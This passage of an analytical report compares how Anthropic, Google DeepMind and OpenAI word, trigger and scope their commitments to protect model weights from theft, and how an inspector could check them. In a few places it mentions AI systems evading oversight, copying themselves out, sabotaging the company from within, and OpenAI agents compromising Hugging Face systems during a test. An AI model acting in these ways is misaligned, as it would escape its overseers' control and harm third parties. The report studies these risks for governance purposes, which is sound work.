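| Text | Key words | Whom they address | What would break the promise |
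|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, version 2.2 (replaced) | "Required" | Anthropic | Failing to meet the standard for a model past the threshold |
| Anthropic's company plan, version 3.4 | "Will maintain or improve on" | Anthropic | Weaker protection than an uncertain baseline |
| Anthropic's industry recommendations, version 3.4 | "Should"; "would likely mean" SL4 | All frontier developers | Nothing, outside the special cases involving competitors |
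| Anthropic's Roadmap goals | "Aim"; "not hard commitments" | Anthropic | Nothing, though failing to report progress would breach the policy |
| Google DeepMind's security levels, version 3.1 | "Recommended" | The whole field | Nothing, on that word alone |
| OpenAI's security practices, version 2 | "We will require", under the title "Illustrative" | OpenAI | A missing practice, if the list is mandatory |

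In August 2026 Axios reported a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, which may soon make OpenAI's entry out of date. OpenAI still used the framework's "Critical" threshold to classify Astra in September, which suggests that version 2 continued to apply, although a new version could keep the same term. If OpenAI moves the security practices into the main text, it may become clear whether they are mandatory. Dropping the words "we will require" would remove the strongest sign that they are.

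## What triggers the duty to protect the weights

However firmly a commitment is worded, it applies only after a model has crossed the relevant threshold. OpenAI, for example, lists independent audits among its practices for models at the "High" threshold. An inspector who learns that no outside auditor has examined the security around an OpenAI model may have found a breach if the model is at that level, but not if it is below. The inspector therefore has to establish the model's level first, and in all three frameworks the company itself decides that level.

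### Which abilities call for which protection

The table lists the triggers in Anthropic's version 2.2, which the company replaced in February 2026, and in the latest published versions from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Framework | What the model can do | Protection for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 | CBRN-3: significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | ASL-3 Security Standard |
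| | AI R&D-4: fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 Security Standard |
| | CBRN-4: substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 expected; never specified |
| | AI R&D-5: dramatically speed up AI development | At least ASL-4; never specified |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | Add to the expected severe harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Security level 2+ |
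| | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | Security level 3 |
| | Fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at similar cost | Security level 4 |
| | Reach a lower "tracked" threshold | No level given |
| OpenAI 2 | Reach High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | The listed High controls |
| | Reach Critical in any of the three | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |

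Anthropic's current policy keeps a trigger much like CBRN-3 for the ASL-3 protections, but SL4 is only a recommendation to the industry.

The companies' policies can treat the same ability very differently. For a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, Google DeepMind recommends Security level 2+, while OpenAI requires its High controls or, at the top level, a halt. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, but the company promised to keep assessing the risk and thought such abilities might come to warrant ASL-3 security. Until it decided they did, a model with outstanding hacking skills and no other dangerous ability could have stayed under the weaker ASL-2 standard without breaching the policy.

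Google DeepMind's Security level 3 applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", resulting in progress well above historical rates. By the time anyone can measure such a speed-up, the weights will have existed for some time under the protection required for the model's other abilities. The trigger for level 4 depends partly on cost, so a model could cross the threshold because computing became cheaper, without any change in its weights.

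Google DeepMind added its tracked thresholds in April 2026 to catch risks that are significant but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons. The other covers models that are good enough at evading basic oversight that the company cannot rule out that they will undermine human control. For both, Google DeepMind judges whether the existing security is adequate rather than recommending a security level.

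Anthropic and OpenAI did not specify the security required at the top of their scales. Anthropic wrote that ASL-4 security would protect against theft by states, and planned to explain what that involved in a future update. It promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. It then replaced the whole policy without having specified ASL-4. OpenAI left a similar gap in April 2025, as the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out, but included an instruction to halt. On paper, neither company could go past the threshold without first writing the missing standard.

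### How a company reaches a finding

Under version 2.2, Anthropic fully assessed a model only if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through the process. That meant either a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. An inspector could check the six months from dates, but would need internal data to check the rest.

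Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that should give warning before a model's capabilities become critical. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to that point, and may move the alert threshold if it is still far away. The company promises a full assessment before a new model's first external release, with an exception for low-risk releases, and otherwise runs the process "as appropriate" during development. A thief can take the weights long before release, so the company could follow this timetable and still lose a dangerous model it had not yet assessed.

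At OpenAI, test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body appointed by the company's leadership. The group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. OpenAI says the finding reflects "holistic judgment" as well as test scores.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much judgment goes into deciding whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI, which released Astra that September, ran four tests for the High threshold in biology and gave each an indicative pass mark based on how well human experts do. Astra clearly passed two, scoring 56 percent against a mark of 31 on virology problems and 48 percent against 36 on faults in laboratory procedures. It failed a third, with 41 percent against 54. On the fourth it scored 63 percent against a mark of 80, but it had refused to answer many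 of the questions. OpenAI counted the refusals as correct to get a cautious upper estimate, which raised the score to 90 percent and gave Astra three passes out of four. OpenAI added that two of the tests might have become too easy, and treated Astra as High as a precaution.

Another assessor could have used the raw scores and counted two passes, and the framework does not set a deciding number of passes. Outsiders can therefore follow OpenAI's reasoning but cannot confirm that the finding was right. In AI self-improvement, OpenAI placed Astra below High, although it solved 78 percent of 41 real bugs from the company's own research. That placement did not affect whether the High controls applied, because one High finding is enough to require them.

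### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic applied the ASL-3 Security Standard for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4, without having concluded that the model had crossed a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests related to CBRN weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3 protection. It was still working out whether the model did, and reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if it did not.

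After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections around its next frontier model, whether or not it had shown that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready before they were needed, and it expected to have to improve them through use. The security measures included limits on outgoing data and approval by two people.

Anthropic called the step precautionary, but on the better reading of its policy, ASL-3 security was a duty from the day it released Opus 4. Had it been optional, a lapse in the controls that June would have been embarrassing but not a breach of the policy. Version 2.2 let Anthropic deploy or store a model only if the model was sufficiently far below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the thresholds, it had to act as though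 the model had crossed one. This rule applied to Opus 4 because Anthropic released it without showing that it was far enough below them.

To release a model under ASL-3, Anthropic also had to determine that the model did not need ASL-4, and it made that finding for Opus 4. It could be confident about the ASL-4 threshold while remaining uncertain about the ASL-3 one, because the ASL-4 threshold requires much greater capabilities. Anthropic could not have released the model without this finding, because no ASL-4 standard existed.

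### Astra

OpenAI faced the same problem at its top level fifteen months later. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework said that OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision of the framework as future work. On September 1, OpenAI found that Astra did have Critical cyber capability, and it did not mention a new version of the framework. OpenAI's expectation was wrong, but it had not promised to update the framework first.

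The instruction to halt development is more serious. OpenAI tightened its security requirements and paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards. By August 18, some Astra training and testing was running under the new requirements, while a significant number of other jobs remained paused. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until August 28.

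Some of the pauses that summer had causes other than the Critical clause. OpenAI had stopped certain training for two weeks after its AI agents, during a test of their hacking skills, compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Whether OpenAI kept the clause depends on whether a doubt is enough to trigger it. The duty to halt applies to a model at the Critical threshold, and in August OpenAI had only a doubt about whether Astra had reached it. If the clause took effect only with the positive finding, OpenAI could say that its new requirements were in place by then. If a doubt was enough, any training run between the night of August 6, when OpenAI reached its first conclusion, and the date it "specified" a Critical standard would be a breach. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish that standard or say who must approve it, so the stricter requirements of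 August might qualify. To check for a breach, an inspector would need the date on which OpenAI settled those requirements and a log of Astra's training runs.

Throughout this period, High was the only OpenAI threshold with a published list of security controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 repeats the definition of Critical cyber capability as its top risk tier but adds no protections for the weights at that tier. It describes one set of protections for all unreleased weights, including encryption and approval by several people. In August OpenAI announced "enhanced model weight protections and encryption" for its more capable models. It had already described encrypting weights in storage and in transit, so outsiders could not tell what it had added. The system card confirms encryption and stronger access controls for Astra's checkpoints (saved copies of the weights)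 but also gives no standard to compare them with.

OpenAI also concluded on September 1 that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It considered two routes to severe cyber harm, malicious people using the model and the model causing harm on its own. Someone who stole the weights would be an extreme case of the first route, but most of the safeguards OpenAI described for that route do not work on a stolen copy. The announcement is therefore weak evidence that the weights had protection suited to a Critical model.

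OpenAI had to use judgment in finding that Astra met the Critical threshold, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Working without expert guidance, Astra broke into a hardened browser after 29 hours, although that copy lacked some of the usual protections, and needed 12 more hours to break into the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. But Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its own tests. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have relied on Irregular's result, but OpenAI read the threshold more cautiously.

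### Doubt or proof

Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted before they had proof that a model had crossed a threshold, but only Anthropic had promised to do so. OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This describes past conduct, so OpenAI remains free to wait for proof in future. Google DeepMind's recommended security levels apply to models "reaching" a critical threshold, and an alert leads first to further assessment.

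A trigger based on doubt has a large advantage for protecting weights, because a company cannot undo a theft that happens while it is still running tests. OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding. If it had waited for that finding before adding protection, Astra's weights would have been under controls meant for a less dangerous model for those 25 days. A trigger that requires proof also gives a company a reason to postpone its tests, because until the tests are done it has no duty to add protection and an inspector would find no breach.

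A duty triggered by doubt can also be easier to check. Under Anthropic's old rule, an inspector could ask for the written argument that a model was safely below the threshold. The ASL-3 duty applied if there was no such argument. Otherwise, the inspector would have to judge whether the argument was convincing, and competent people might disagree.

The weakness of such a trigger is that nobody can rule out a capability completely, so the company has to say how much doubt is enough to trigger the duty. Anthropic asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely available ways of improving it after training. For AI research, it also offered a simpler test, which counted a model as below both thresholds if it could not do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks by itself. The result is fairly clear when a model fails this test, but when a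 model passes, the company still has to judge whether it has reached either threshold.

If a small doubt is enough to trigger protections, the company may also spend money guarding a model that never needed them. Anthropic could accept this expense for Opus 4 because it had already started building the ASL-3 protections. At the next level up, Anthropic would have had to respond to doubt by meeting a standard it had not written, and OpenAI's framework required OpenAI to stop work altogether. A company in that position has a strong reason to decide that its doubts are small, or to read "halt" as "slow down". Two cases cannot establish how often this happens, but they suggest that a trigger based on doubt is most credible when the company has written the next standard, and begun to build the protections, before its models come close to needing them.

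## Which attackers each commitment covers and which it leaves out

None of the three companies promises to stop every attacker from stealing its model weights, even for models that need stronger protection. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard listed the attackers it covered and those it did not. Google DeepMind describes two kinds of attacker that its Security level 2+ should address. OpenAI says very little about which attackers its protections should stop.

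### Anthropic's two lists

Under version 2.2 of its policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It sorted the attackers as follows:

- In scope: hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause), criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.
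- Out of scope: state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new attack chains using zero-day attacks.

An attack chain is a series of steps that together get an intruder to the target, and a zero-day attack exploits a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about. Anthropic also put some insiders out of scope in a footnote to the phrase "internal employees".

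Anthropic divided state attackers by method. An intelligence agency was in scope when it scanned thousands of companies for a known flaw, but out of scope when it studied Anthropic and built an attack for it. RAND's classes similarly describe operations rather than organisations. Some attacks fit neither Anthropic's in-scope list nor its out-of-scope list. A state that used a new attack chain against thousands of companies at once would not be specifically targeting Anthropic, but Anthropic counted state attacks as untargeted only if they did not use new chains.

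Anthropic described the standard more broadly in the policy's summary than in the lists, as protection against "non-state attackers" with no exception for the ten groups. An inspector would sensibly follow the detailed lists, but someone who read only the opening pages would think Anthropic had promised more.

### How the scope narrowed

In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic wrote that ASL-3 security should harden against non-state attackers and "provide some defense against state-level attackers." "Some defense" is vague, but it did not exclude states that targeted the company. Anthropic introduced the two lists in October 2024.

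In that same revision, version 2.0, Anthropic set one threshold for models that could either automate an entry-level AI researcher's work or dramatically speed up AI development. It required at least ASL-3 security for these models and still expected to require a higher standard that would stop theft by states. In March 2025, Anthropic split the threshold in two. Dramatic acceleration still called for protection against states, but automating an entry-level researcher's work now called only for ASL-3.

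At that point, Anthropic also promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14, 2025, it widened the exclusion to cover both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, and called the change "a minor revision". Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.

Critics suspected that Anthropic had lowered its standard because its controls did not meet the old one. The timing is consistent with that, but also with Anthropic reviewing the standard closely before first applying it and deciding that part of it served little purpose. An inspector could find out when Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and whether its controls met the old footnote at that time. If Anthropic reached that conclusion before May 14 and its controls fell short, the old policy required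 it to act promptly to reduce the risk until it met the standard.

### An insider's access, not skill

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. A "basic" insider has neither kind of access. The definition of "sophisticated" therefore includes a new engineer who knows nothing about hacking but can request access, and it may leave out an expert hacker in the accounts department.

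This excludes the people best placed to steal the weights from "internal employees". Anthropic still had to protect against employees who would first need to break into the relevant systems, but not against those whose jobs already gave them access. The number of people excluded depends on who "can request" access and which systems count as processing weights. If any engineer could file a request, Anthropic had excluded most of its technical staff.

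The two definitions also overlap, so an employee who can request access but has not yet received any counts as basic under one and sophisticated under the other. If that employee stole the weights, inspectors could disagree about whether Anthropic had promised to stop the theft.

Apart from that overlap, the new wording is easier to check than the old, because an inspector can look up an employee's permissions but would have to judge whether someone was "highly sophisticated". The edit that made the exclusion clearer also weakened Anthropic's commitment. One part is still hard to check. The commitment excludes basic insiders whom a state has compromised, so whether it covers a particular accountant could depend on whether a state is secretly paying him.

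In explaining the change, Anthropic said the danger at its weapons threshold came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. It also thought the few employees capable of theft did not change the risk much. At its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, it was mainly concerned about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which does not require stealing weights.

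The argument about weapons assumes that an employee who steals the weights will keep them. But even if few employees could steal the weights, one who published them online could give many people a model without safeguards. Anthropic could not withdraw that model, whereas it can fix a jailbreak in its own service. Anthropic may still be right that jailbreaks are the more likely route.

### Employees of the cloud companies

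Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models in their own data centres, so some of their staff can physically reach machines that hold the weights. Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that this probably put Anthropic in breach of the ASL-3 standard, which covered attacks by corporate espionage teams. Such a team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's support, could get almost unlimited access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, because very few protections work against someone with free physical access.

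Habryka also argued that the exclusion for well-resourced non-state groups did not help Anthropic. Such a theft would need neither a state's backing nor a new attack chain. If companies like Amazon and Google counted, it would be hard to keep the list of excluded groups to about ten. Even a rough number is useful, because it limits how many groups Anthropic can exclude.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May amendment on insiders addressed the concern. Karnofsky also replied that the attack was out of scope. He counted people at partner companies as insiders if they had authorised access, citing a definition from the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

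Habryka had asked 5 to 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and thought Karnofsky's reading was unusual. He estimated that it excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, while other readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He explained that he had taken "sophisticated" to mean having this authorisation, and did not know why the footnote referred to access to systems instead.

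The difference matters for someone like a data-centre manager who can reach the machines but isn't authorised to use the weights. Anthropic had excluded her if an outsider with access to the machines counts as an insider. But if only people with authorised access to the weights count, Anthropic had to be highly protected against her stealing them for an espionage team. Karnofsky guessed that people in her position would find theft quite difficult, but he wasn't confident.

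Neither side thought an attempt was likely. Habryka estimated a roughly 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and Karnofsky doubted that they had teams for stealing from partners. But Anthropic had promised protection against attempts by espionage teams, however rare, so the low odds do not show whether it complied. Since well-informed readers disagreed about who counted as an insider, an inspector could not have determined compliance from the text either.

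Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. Anthropic dropped the lists of attackers in its 2026 rewrite, and version 3.4 does not define "insider". The dispute could still matter, because Anthropic plans to maintain or improve on its "ASL-3 protections", and the lists are its fullest account of which attackers those protections were meant to stop.

### Google DeepMind's reasons for going no higher

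Google DeepMind bases its Security level 2+ on RAND's SL2 and adds measures "designed to address" insider threats and well-resourced external non-state actors. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, earlier versions recommended plain SL2, which RAND did not intend to stop insiders. Google DeepMind does not list the attackers that its commitments leave out.

Level 2+ covers employees with daily access to the weights as insiders, whereas Anthropic's footnote had excluded them. However, a company can "address" a risk without reducing it much, for example by running background checks that miss most insiders. Google DeepMind also does not define "well-resourced". RAND's OC3 consists of crime syndicates and insiders, so level 2+ is aimed at much the same attackers as SL3, but it lacks SL3's goal of a system that would probably thwart them.

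Google DeepMind explains each of its recommendations, and most of the explanations include a reason for not going higher:

| Capability | Level | Reason for protection | Reason for going no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 2+ | Defences against some of these threats are hard to build | The people who would gain most are unlikely to attempt theft at OC3 level |
| Cyberattacks | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model | Automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm; more security would slow innovation |
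| Manipulation | 2+ | Misuse could cause harm on a large scale | The harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself; more security would slow innovation |
| Accelerating AI research | 3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models | The speed-up should come from models built into workflows, so the weights alone matter less |
| Fully automating a research team | 4 | A thief with enough computers could soon reach far greater capabilities | None given |

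The reason for stopping at level 2+ on CBRN weapons assumes that whoever steals the weights will also use them. A small terrorist group may be unable to break into Google, but a criminal syndicate could steal the weights and sell or publish them. Google DeepMind acknowledges part of this problem by warning about leaks, and the added measures against well-resourced groups partly address it. Anthropic's argument about insiders has the same weakness.

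On cyberattacks, Google DeepMind accepts that states might want the model but decides that the cost of stopping them is probably too high. Level 2+ therefore in effect excludes targeted attacks by states, though Google DeepMind never says this explicitly and readers have to infer it from the term "non-state".

The two companies disagree more directly about models that can do AI research. Google DeepMind recommends level 3 because it thinks stealing such a model could affect society's ability to govern AI for a long time. Anthropic left some insiders out partly because its threat models for research generally did not depend on theft. Both could be right, because Anthropic was discussing a less capable model that could replace an entry-level researcher. But a rival lab might still want to steal a model that does entry-level research cheaply and quickly.

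Google DeepMind also considers the model itself as a possible attacker, one that neither of Anthropic's lists includes. It notes that security for research-capable models helps stop a model from copying itself out, and that RAND did not design its scale for this case.

Google DeepMind also states that its baseline controls are enough, without additional measures, for "insider misuse" at the thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. That statement appears among its rules for releasing models and seems to concern employees who use a model to do harm, while Level 2+ deals with employees who steal one.

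### OpenAI's unnamed adversaries

OpenAI's appendix on security refers to "external and internal adversaries" and does not name or exclude any class of attacker. The phrase covers outsiders and employees alike, from amateurs to foreign intelligence services.

OpenAI does not specify which attackers its commitment covers. Read literally, the commitment promises more than either of the other companies' because it excludes no one. But no company could stop every possible thief, so the commitment can only reasonably be read as setting a lower standard. It neither excludes theft by a foreign agency nor specifically promises to prevent it, so an inspector could not tell from the wording whether such a theft broke the commitment.

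The main text of OpenAI's framework says that its High threshold in biology and chemistry reflects a concern about terrorism by non-state actors, helped by a model that guides novices. This describes the people who might use a stolen model. Google DeepMind also argues that such people would be weak thieves, but OpenAI does not, so the passage doesn't show how capable a thief OpenAI means to stop.

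### When the finding depends on the thief

The same theft could count differently under different companies' wording:

| Thief | Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, version 2.2 | Google DeepMind's level 2+ |
|---|---|---|
| Organised crime group | In scope | In scope |
| Intelligence agency scanning for known flaws | In scope | Probably in scope, through SL2 |
| Intelligence agency targeting the company | Out of scope | Not named |
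| Employee with access to systems that process weights | Out of scope | In scope |
| Employee who has no such access and cannot request it | In scope, unless a state has compromised them | In scope |
| Worker at an outside cloud company | Disputed | Not stated |

A commitment that names the attackers it covers is easier to check before any theft occurs. Testers hired to break into Anthropic under the ASL-3 standard would have known to imitate a criminal group without help from staff who had access to the weights. Testers at OpenAI would have to decide which attacker to imitate, and two competent teams could choose differently and reach opposite findings.

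Excluding some attackers can make it harder to tell, after a theft, whether a company kept its commitment. Suppose a thief breaks in using a stolen password and a flaw in the company's remote-access software. Under Anthropic's lists, the theft is evidence that the company broke its commitment if the thief works for a crime group, but the attack is out of scope if the thief works for a government agency that chose the company as its target. The traces may look the same in both cases, and the company has an interest in blaming the agency.

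Even knowing for certain who stole the weights would not settle whether Anthropic kept its commitment. Anthropic promised strong protection against "most" attempts, so it could have complied even if one criminal group succeeded. It could still have broken the commitment if the thief was an intelligence agency, because criminals might have been able to use the same weakness.

An inspector could often learn more by asking how the thief got in than by trying to identify the thief. If the attack required only an ordinary stolen password and a flaw that the company had failed to patch, criminal groups could have carried it out too. That would be evidence that the company had failed to protect against such groups, even if the thief was someone else. This test works less well for insiders, because Anthropic's exclusion depended on the person's access and on whether a state had compromised them.

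The scope of a promise can also change in practice while its wording stays the same. Anthropic's old promise excluded non-state groups only if they had both the ability to build new zero-day attack chains and state-level resources or backing. If a modest criminal gang can now use an AI model to find unknown flaws, it has the ability but not the resources, so it stays in scope. The promise would therefore become harder to keep as AI improves.

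### A premise that an inspector could test

Anthropic's stated reason for excluding targeted attacks by states was that further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm, not simply that such attacks are hard to stop. Anthropic's own tests could show this claim to be wrong.

Version 2.2 connected the claim to a threshold by requiring Anthropic to check, before relying on ASL-3, that a model was well below CBRN-4, the threshold for helping a state's weapons programme. An inspector could therefore ask for the report on that check. The connection was weaker at first because Anthropic was still defining the thresholds that would require ASL-4 when it introduced the exclusion in October 2024. It added CBRN-4 only in March 2025.

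The claim was also broader than the tests. A state can do harm with a model in ways other than building CBRN weapons or speeding up AI research, such as by breaking into power grids. Version 2.2 had no cyber threshold, so a model could pass every check needed to stay under ASL-3 and still be very useful to a state's hackers. The company had excluded those hackers on the ground that the model would not help them much.

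### The SL4 recommendation and Anthropic's own plan

In 2026 Anthropic moved protection against theft by states, which it had expected to require under ASL-4, into its recommendations for the industry:

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Attackers in its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve on ASL-3 protections | Individuals and relatively small teams; precautions against opportunistic theft |
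| New chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use | Well-resourced groups; security roughly at RAND SL4 |
| Automated AI research | Research into extreme security; complete logs, searched for threats including insiders | Any group, including those backed by top-tier states, with security roughly at SL4; insiders with the highest access |

For known weapons, Anthropic's plan goes further than its recommendation, because ASL-3 was meant to stop organised crime as well as opportunists. For the more dangerous capabilities, the recommendation goes further than the plan. If an inspector found that a targeted state attack could reach the weights of a model that can automate research, Anthropic would have failed to meet the recommendation but would not have breached its plan.

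The recommendation is also inconsistent. Anthropic wants developers to argue that stealing the weights would not make any group, even one backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 is meant to stop only a leading state's standard operations, not its top-priority ones. Anthropic hedges its recommendation of SL4 with "likely" and "roughly", and would base the level on the strongest plausible attacker. If that attacker is a top-tier state making an all-out effort, SL4 is too low.

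Anthropic also recommends a new exclusion, under which developers would not have to treat other actors as threats to their weights if a credible, industry-wide safety regime bound those actors. This could eventually settle the argument about cloud companies, since Google could hold a rival's weights without counting as a threat if both companies were under the regime. For now, a developer that wanted to use the exclusion would have to show that such a regime existed.

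Anthropic's recommendation on insiders is nearly the opposite of its 2025 footnote, which excluded employees with access to the relevant systems from the attackers ASL-3 had to stop. Anthropic now recommends that developers of models that can automate research guard against malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. Its own plan for these insiders is to log critical development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour. This may identify a thief, but it won't prevent the theft if the search finds it only after the weights have left the company.

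## Clauses that name a control, and what would test each

All three companies name measures that an inspector could look for, such as a second approval or a lock on a door. But they usually describe these measures with verbs that commit them to little, so an inspector may find that a control is missing and still be unable to say that the company broke a promise.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to build "strong perimeters and access controls around sensitive assets". It added "we expect this will include" physical security, encryption and several other measures. The protections had to be strong, but the policy did not strictly require any of the listed measures. If Anthropic had left its weights unencrypted, an inspector would have had evidence of a weak perimeter, but not of a breach in itself.

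Google DeepMind introduces its examples for Security level 2+ with "may include, for example", so it could omit all of them without breaching the framework. It also explains that its levels refer to RAND's goals and principles, not RAND's lists of concrete measures, so an inspector can't treat RAND's SL2 list as part of the framework.

The OpenAI appendix uses "must" for some practices and "should" or "may" for others, which adds to the doubt about whether the whole list is mandatory.

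Anthropic and OpenAI describe further controls outside these policies. Anthropic published non-binding plans in October 2024 and, in May 2025, a report on a selection of the more than 100 new controls it had built for ASL-3. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a "non-exhaustive" list of controls, written in the present tense. An inspector can check whether such a description is true on a given day, but the description doesn't commit the company to keeping the control.

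| Type of control | Anthropic, policy 2.2 and May 2025 report | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | OpenAI, Preparedness and Governance Frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and approval | Expects "weight access minimization"; reports that a second person approves access | Level 3 "may include" measures against "unilateral access" | Two proofs of identity: "must". Further approvals: "may". Multi-party approval given as an example |
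| Encryption | Expected; reported in place | Not among the level 2+ examples | Weights encrypted "at rest and in transit" |
| Devices and code | Expects control over which programs run; reports it, with signed code changes | Isolated processing of untrusted inputs | Managed devices: "must". Multi-person approval of critical changes: "should" |
| Monitoring | Expects log management and decoys; reports both | Searches for intruders; 24/7 incident response | "24x7 on-call staff" |
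| Outbound data | Reports limits, without a figure | Level 3 "may include" measures against data theft | "Restricted egress by default" |
| Supply chain | Expects a software inventory and checks on components; reports vetted vendors | Review of training data for tampering | "Reputable sources" |
| Staffing | Expects roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees; reports 5.2 percent | Insider risk teams; background checks | Staff screened and trained |
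| Physical security | Expected; reports office security and destruction of storage media | Level 4 "may include" stronger data-centre security | Access controls and inspections at hosting sites |

Anthropic's entries come from 2025 because its current plan for models that could help make known weapons names no security controls. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry for such models do name one, central control over outside applications and software updates.

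### The threat model behind the list

Before choosing controls, a company has to work out how a thief might reach the weights, a process called threat modelling. The first criterion of the ASL-3 standard required Anthropic to follow good practice for this, "such as" using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and to plan how it would revise the threat model. OpenAI requires threat models that cover outsiders and insiders, with regular reviews.

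These are process clauses. An inspector with inside access can confirm that a threat model exists and see when the company last revised it, but would have to judge whether it "sufficiently" captures the risks, as Anthropic's criterion required.

Anthropic's May 2025 report groups the routes to its weights under six headings: employees' devices, suppliers, physical attacks, cloud systems, turning limited access into fuller access, and removing data. An inspector could ask Anthropic to show a working control for each route. If it could not, either the threat model or the list of controls would be incomplete.

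### Access and approval

A two-person rule stops one employee, or a thief using one employee's account, from reaching the weights alone. In July 2023 Anthropic wrote that it was implementing such controls and proposed that governments could require the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from to use them.

Anthropic reported that by May 2025 it had automated the approval procedure it had planned in October 2024, and that each permission expired on its own.

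An inspector could start by requesting access, having nobody approve it, and checking that access is refused. A more thorough test would compare the approvals with the storage system's log of who opened the weight files. Any opening without a matching approval would be a failure unless the company had granted an exception, so the inspector would also need the list of exceptions. In the same report, Anthropic includes "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" in its continuing work but doesn't specify which controls had them.

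The approval rule applies to employees but not to software. The servers that answer customers have to load the weights without a person approving each load, so an engineer who can change the servers' code might be able to copy the weights without requesting access. In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic paired the rule with mandatory review of production code, which would close much of this gap.

The report's description of the two-person rule is checkable, because two competent inspectors with inside access should agree on whether the rule works as described. The policy itself forecast "weight access minimization and monitoring", which is harder to check because an inspector could not tell how few people would count as the minimum.

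OpenAI's firmest wording on access is in its appendix, which says employees "must authenticate" with multi-factor authentication, meaning at least one more proof of identity besides a password, and must use managed devices that meet the company's security baselines. If the appendix is mandatory, an inspector with inside access could check the clause by trying to log in with only a password, then searching the login system's settings for exempt accounts. OpenAI also requires "strong" multi-factor authentication for access to its models, but does not specify whether a code sent by text message is strong enough. Anthropic reports using hardware keys, which is less open to interpretation.

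OpenAI's two documents differ on approval by a second person. The appendix says access to models "may require additional approvals", so OpenAI could let one person in alone without breaching it. The governance framework lists multi-party approval among the access controls that protect "unreleased model weights", but puts "e.g." in front of the list, so inspectors could disagree about whether every access needs two approvals. "Unreleased" might also mean either the weights of models that OpenAI has not launched or all weights that it has not published for download. The second reading makes more sense for a control against theft, because the weights of a launched model are still worth stealing. Until OpenAI settles both points, an inspector can't check the two-person clause.

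Google DeepMind names measures against "unilateral access" only at level 3. Its examples for models past the weapons or cyber threshold do not include a two-person rule. The company notes that its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, so it may well have such a rule for these models, but the framework has no clause on this for an inspector to check.

### Encryption

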